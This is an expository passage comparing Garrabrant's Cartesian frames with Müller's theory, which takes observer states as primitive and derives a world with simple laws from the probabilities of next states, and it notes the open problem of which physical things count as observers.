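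These results are a problem only if Cartesian frames are used to detect agency. Garrabrant uses them to describe a situation as it looks to an agent that still has a choice to make. Deterministic dynamics give one outcome for each starting state and don't mark any alternatives as options, so on this view the agent's options have to be assumed and can't be derived from the dynamics. The approach reduces two undefined terms, observation and action, to one. It includes no reward or utility because it covers only what an agent could do, not what it wants.

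### Starting from the observer

Müller instead takes observations as primitive and tries to derive the physical world from them. An *observer state* is a finite string of zeros and ones that represents all the information in an observer at one moment, including memories and information the observer is unaware of. The theory's basic quantity is the chance of each next state given the present one, which Müller calculates from the probabilities $P_U$. These favour strings with short programs, much as AIXI favours simple environments, but Müller's programs take no actions as input. He treats the probabilities as real chances rather than beliefs. In his example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of next being in a state of falling, even if it is too simple to believe anything.

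One reason for starting here is that a full physical description doesn't seem to answer some questions about what an observer will see. For example, someone who learns that a computer will scan their brain and run several simulations of it may know every physical fact about the computer and still not know what to expect next. Another reason is that a theory assuming a world with simple laws can't explain why there is one.

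Müller claims that because continuations with short programs are more probable, an observer should come to see what looks like an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. He also argues that different observers will usually agree about this world in the long run, though he expects exceptions in extreme situations.

Müller acknowledges that his theory is incomplete. Each new state is the old one with one more bit added, so his observers never forget anything, and he doesn't know how to define the probabilities of new states for observers that can forget. His observers also take no actions and have no goals, so the theory covers observations but not actions or rewards, the other two terms that standard models of agents leave undefined.

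Müller's theory also does not determine which physical things are observers. It treats every finite string as the state of some conceivable observer, and Müller says there is no need to settle where a brain's boundary lies. To find out whether a metal strip observes the room, someone would still have to match strings to states of the metal. Müller allows almost any encoding of observer states as strings, so without restrictions like Chalmers's, a rock's states would match an observer's just as well.
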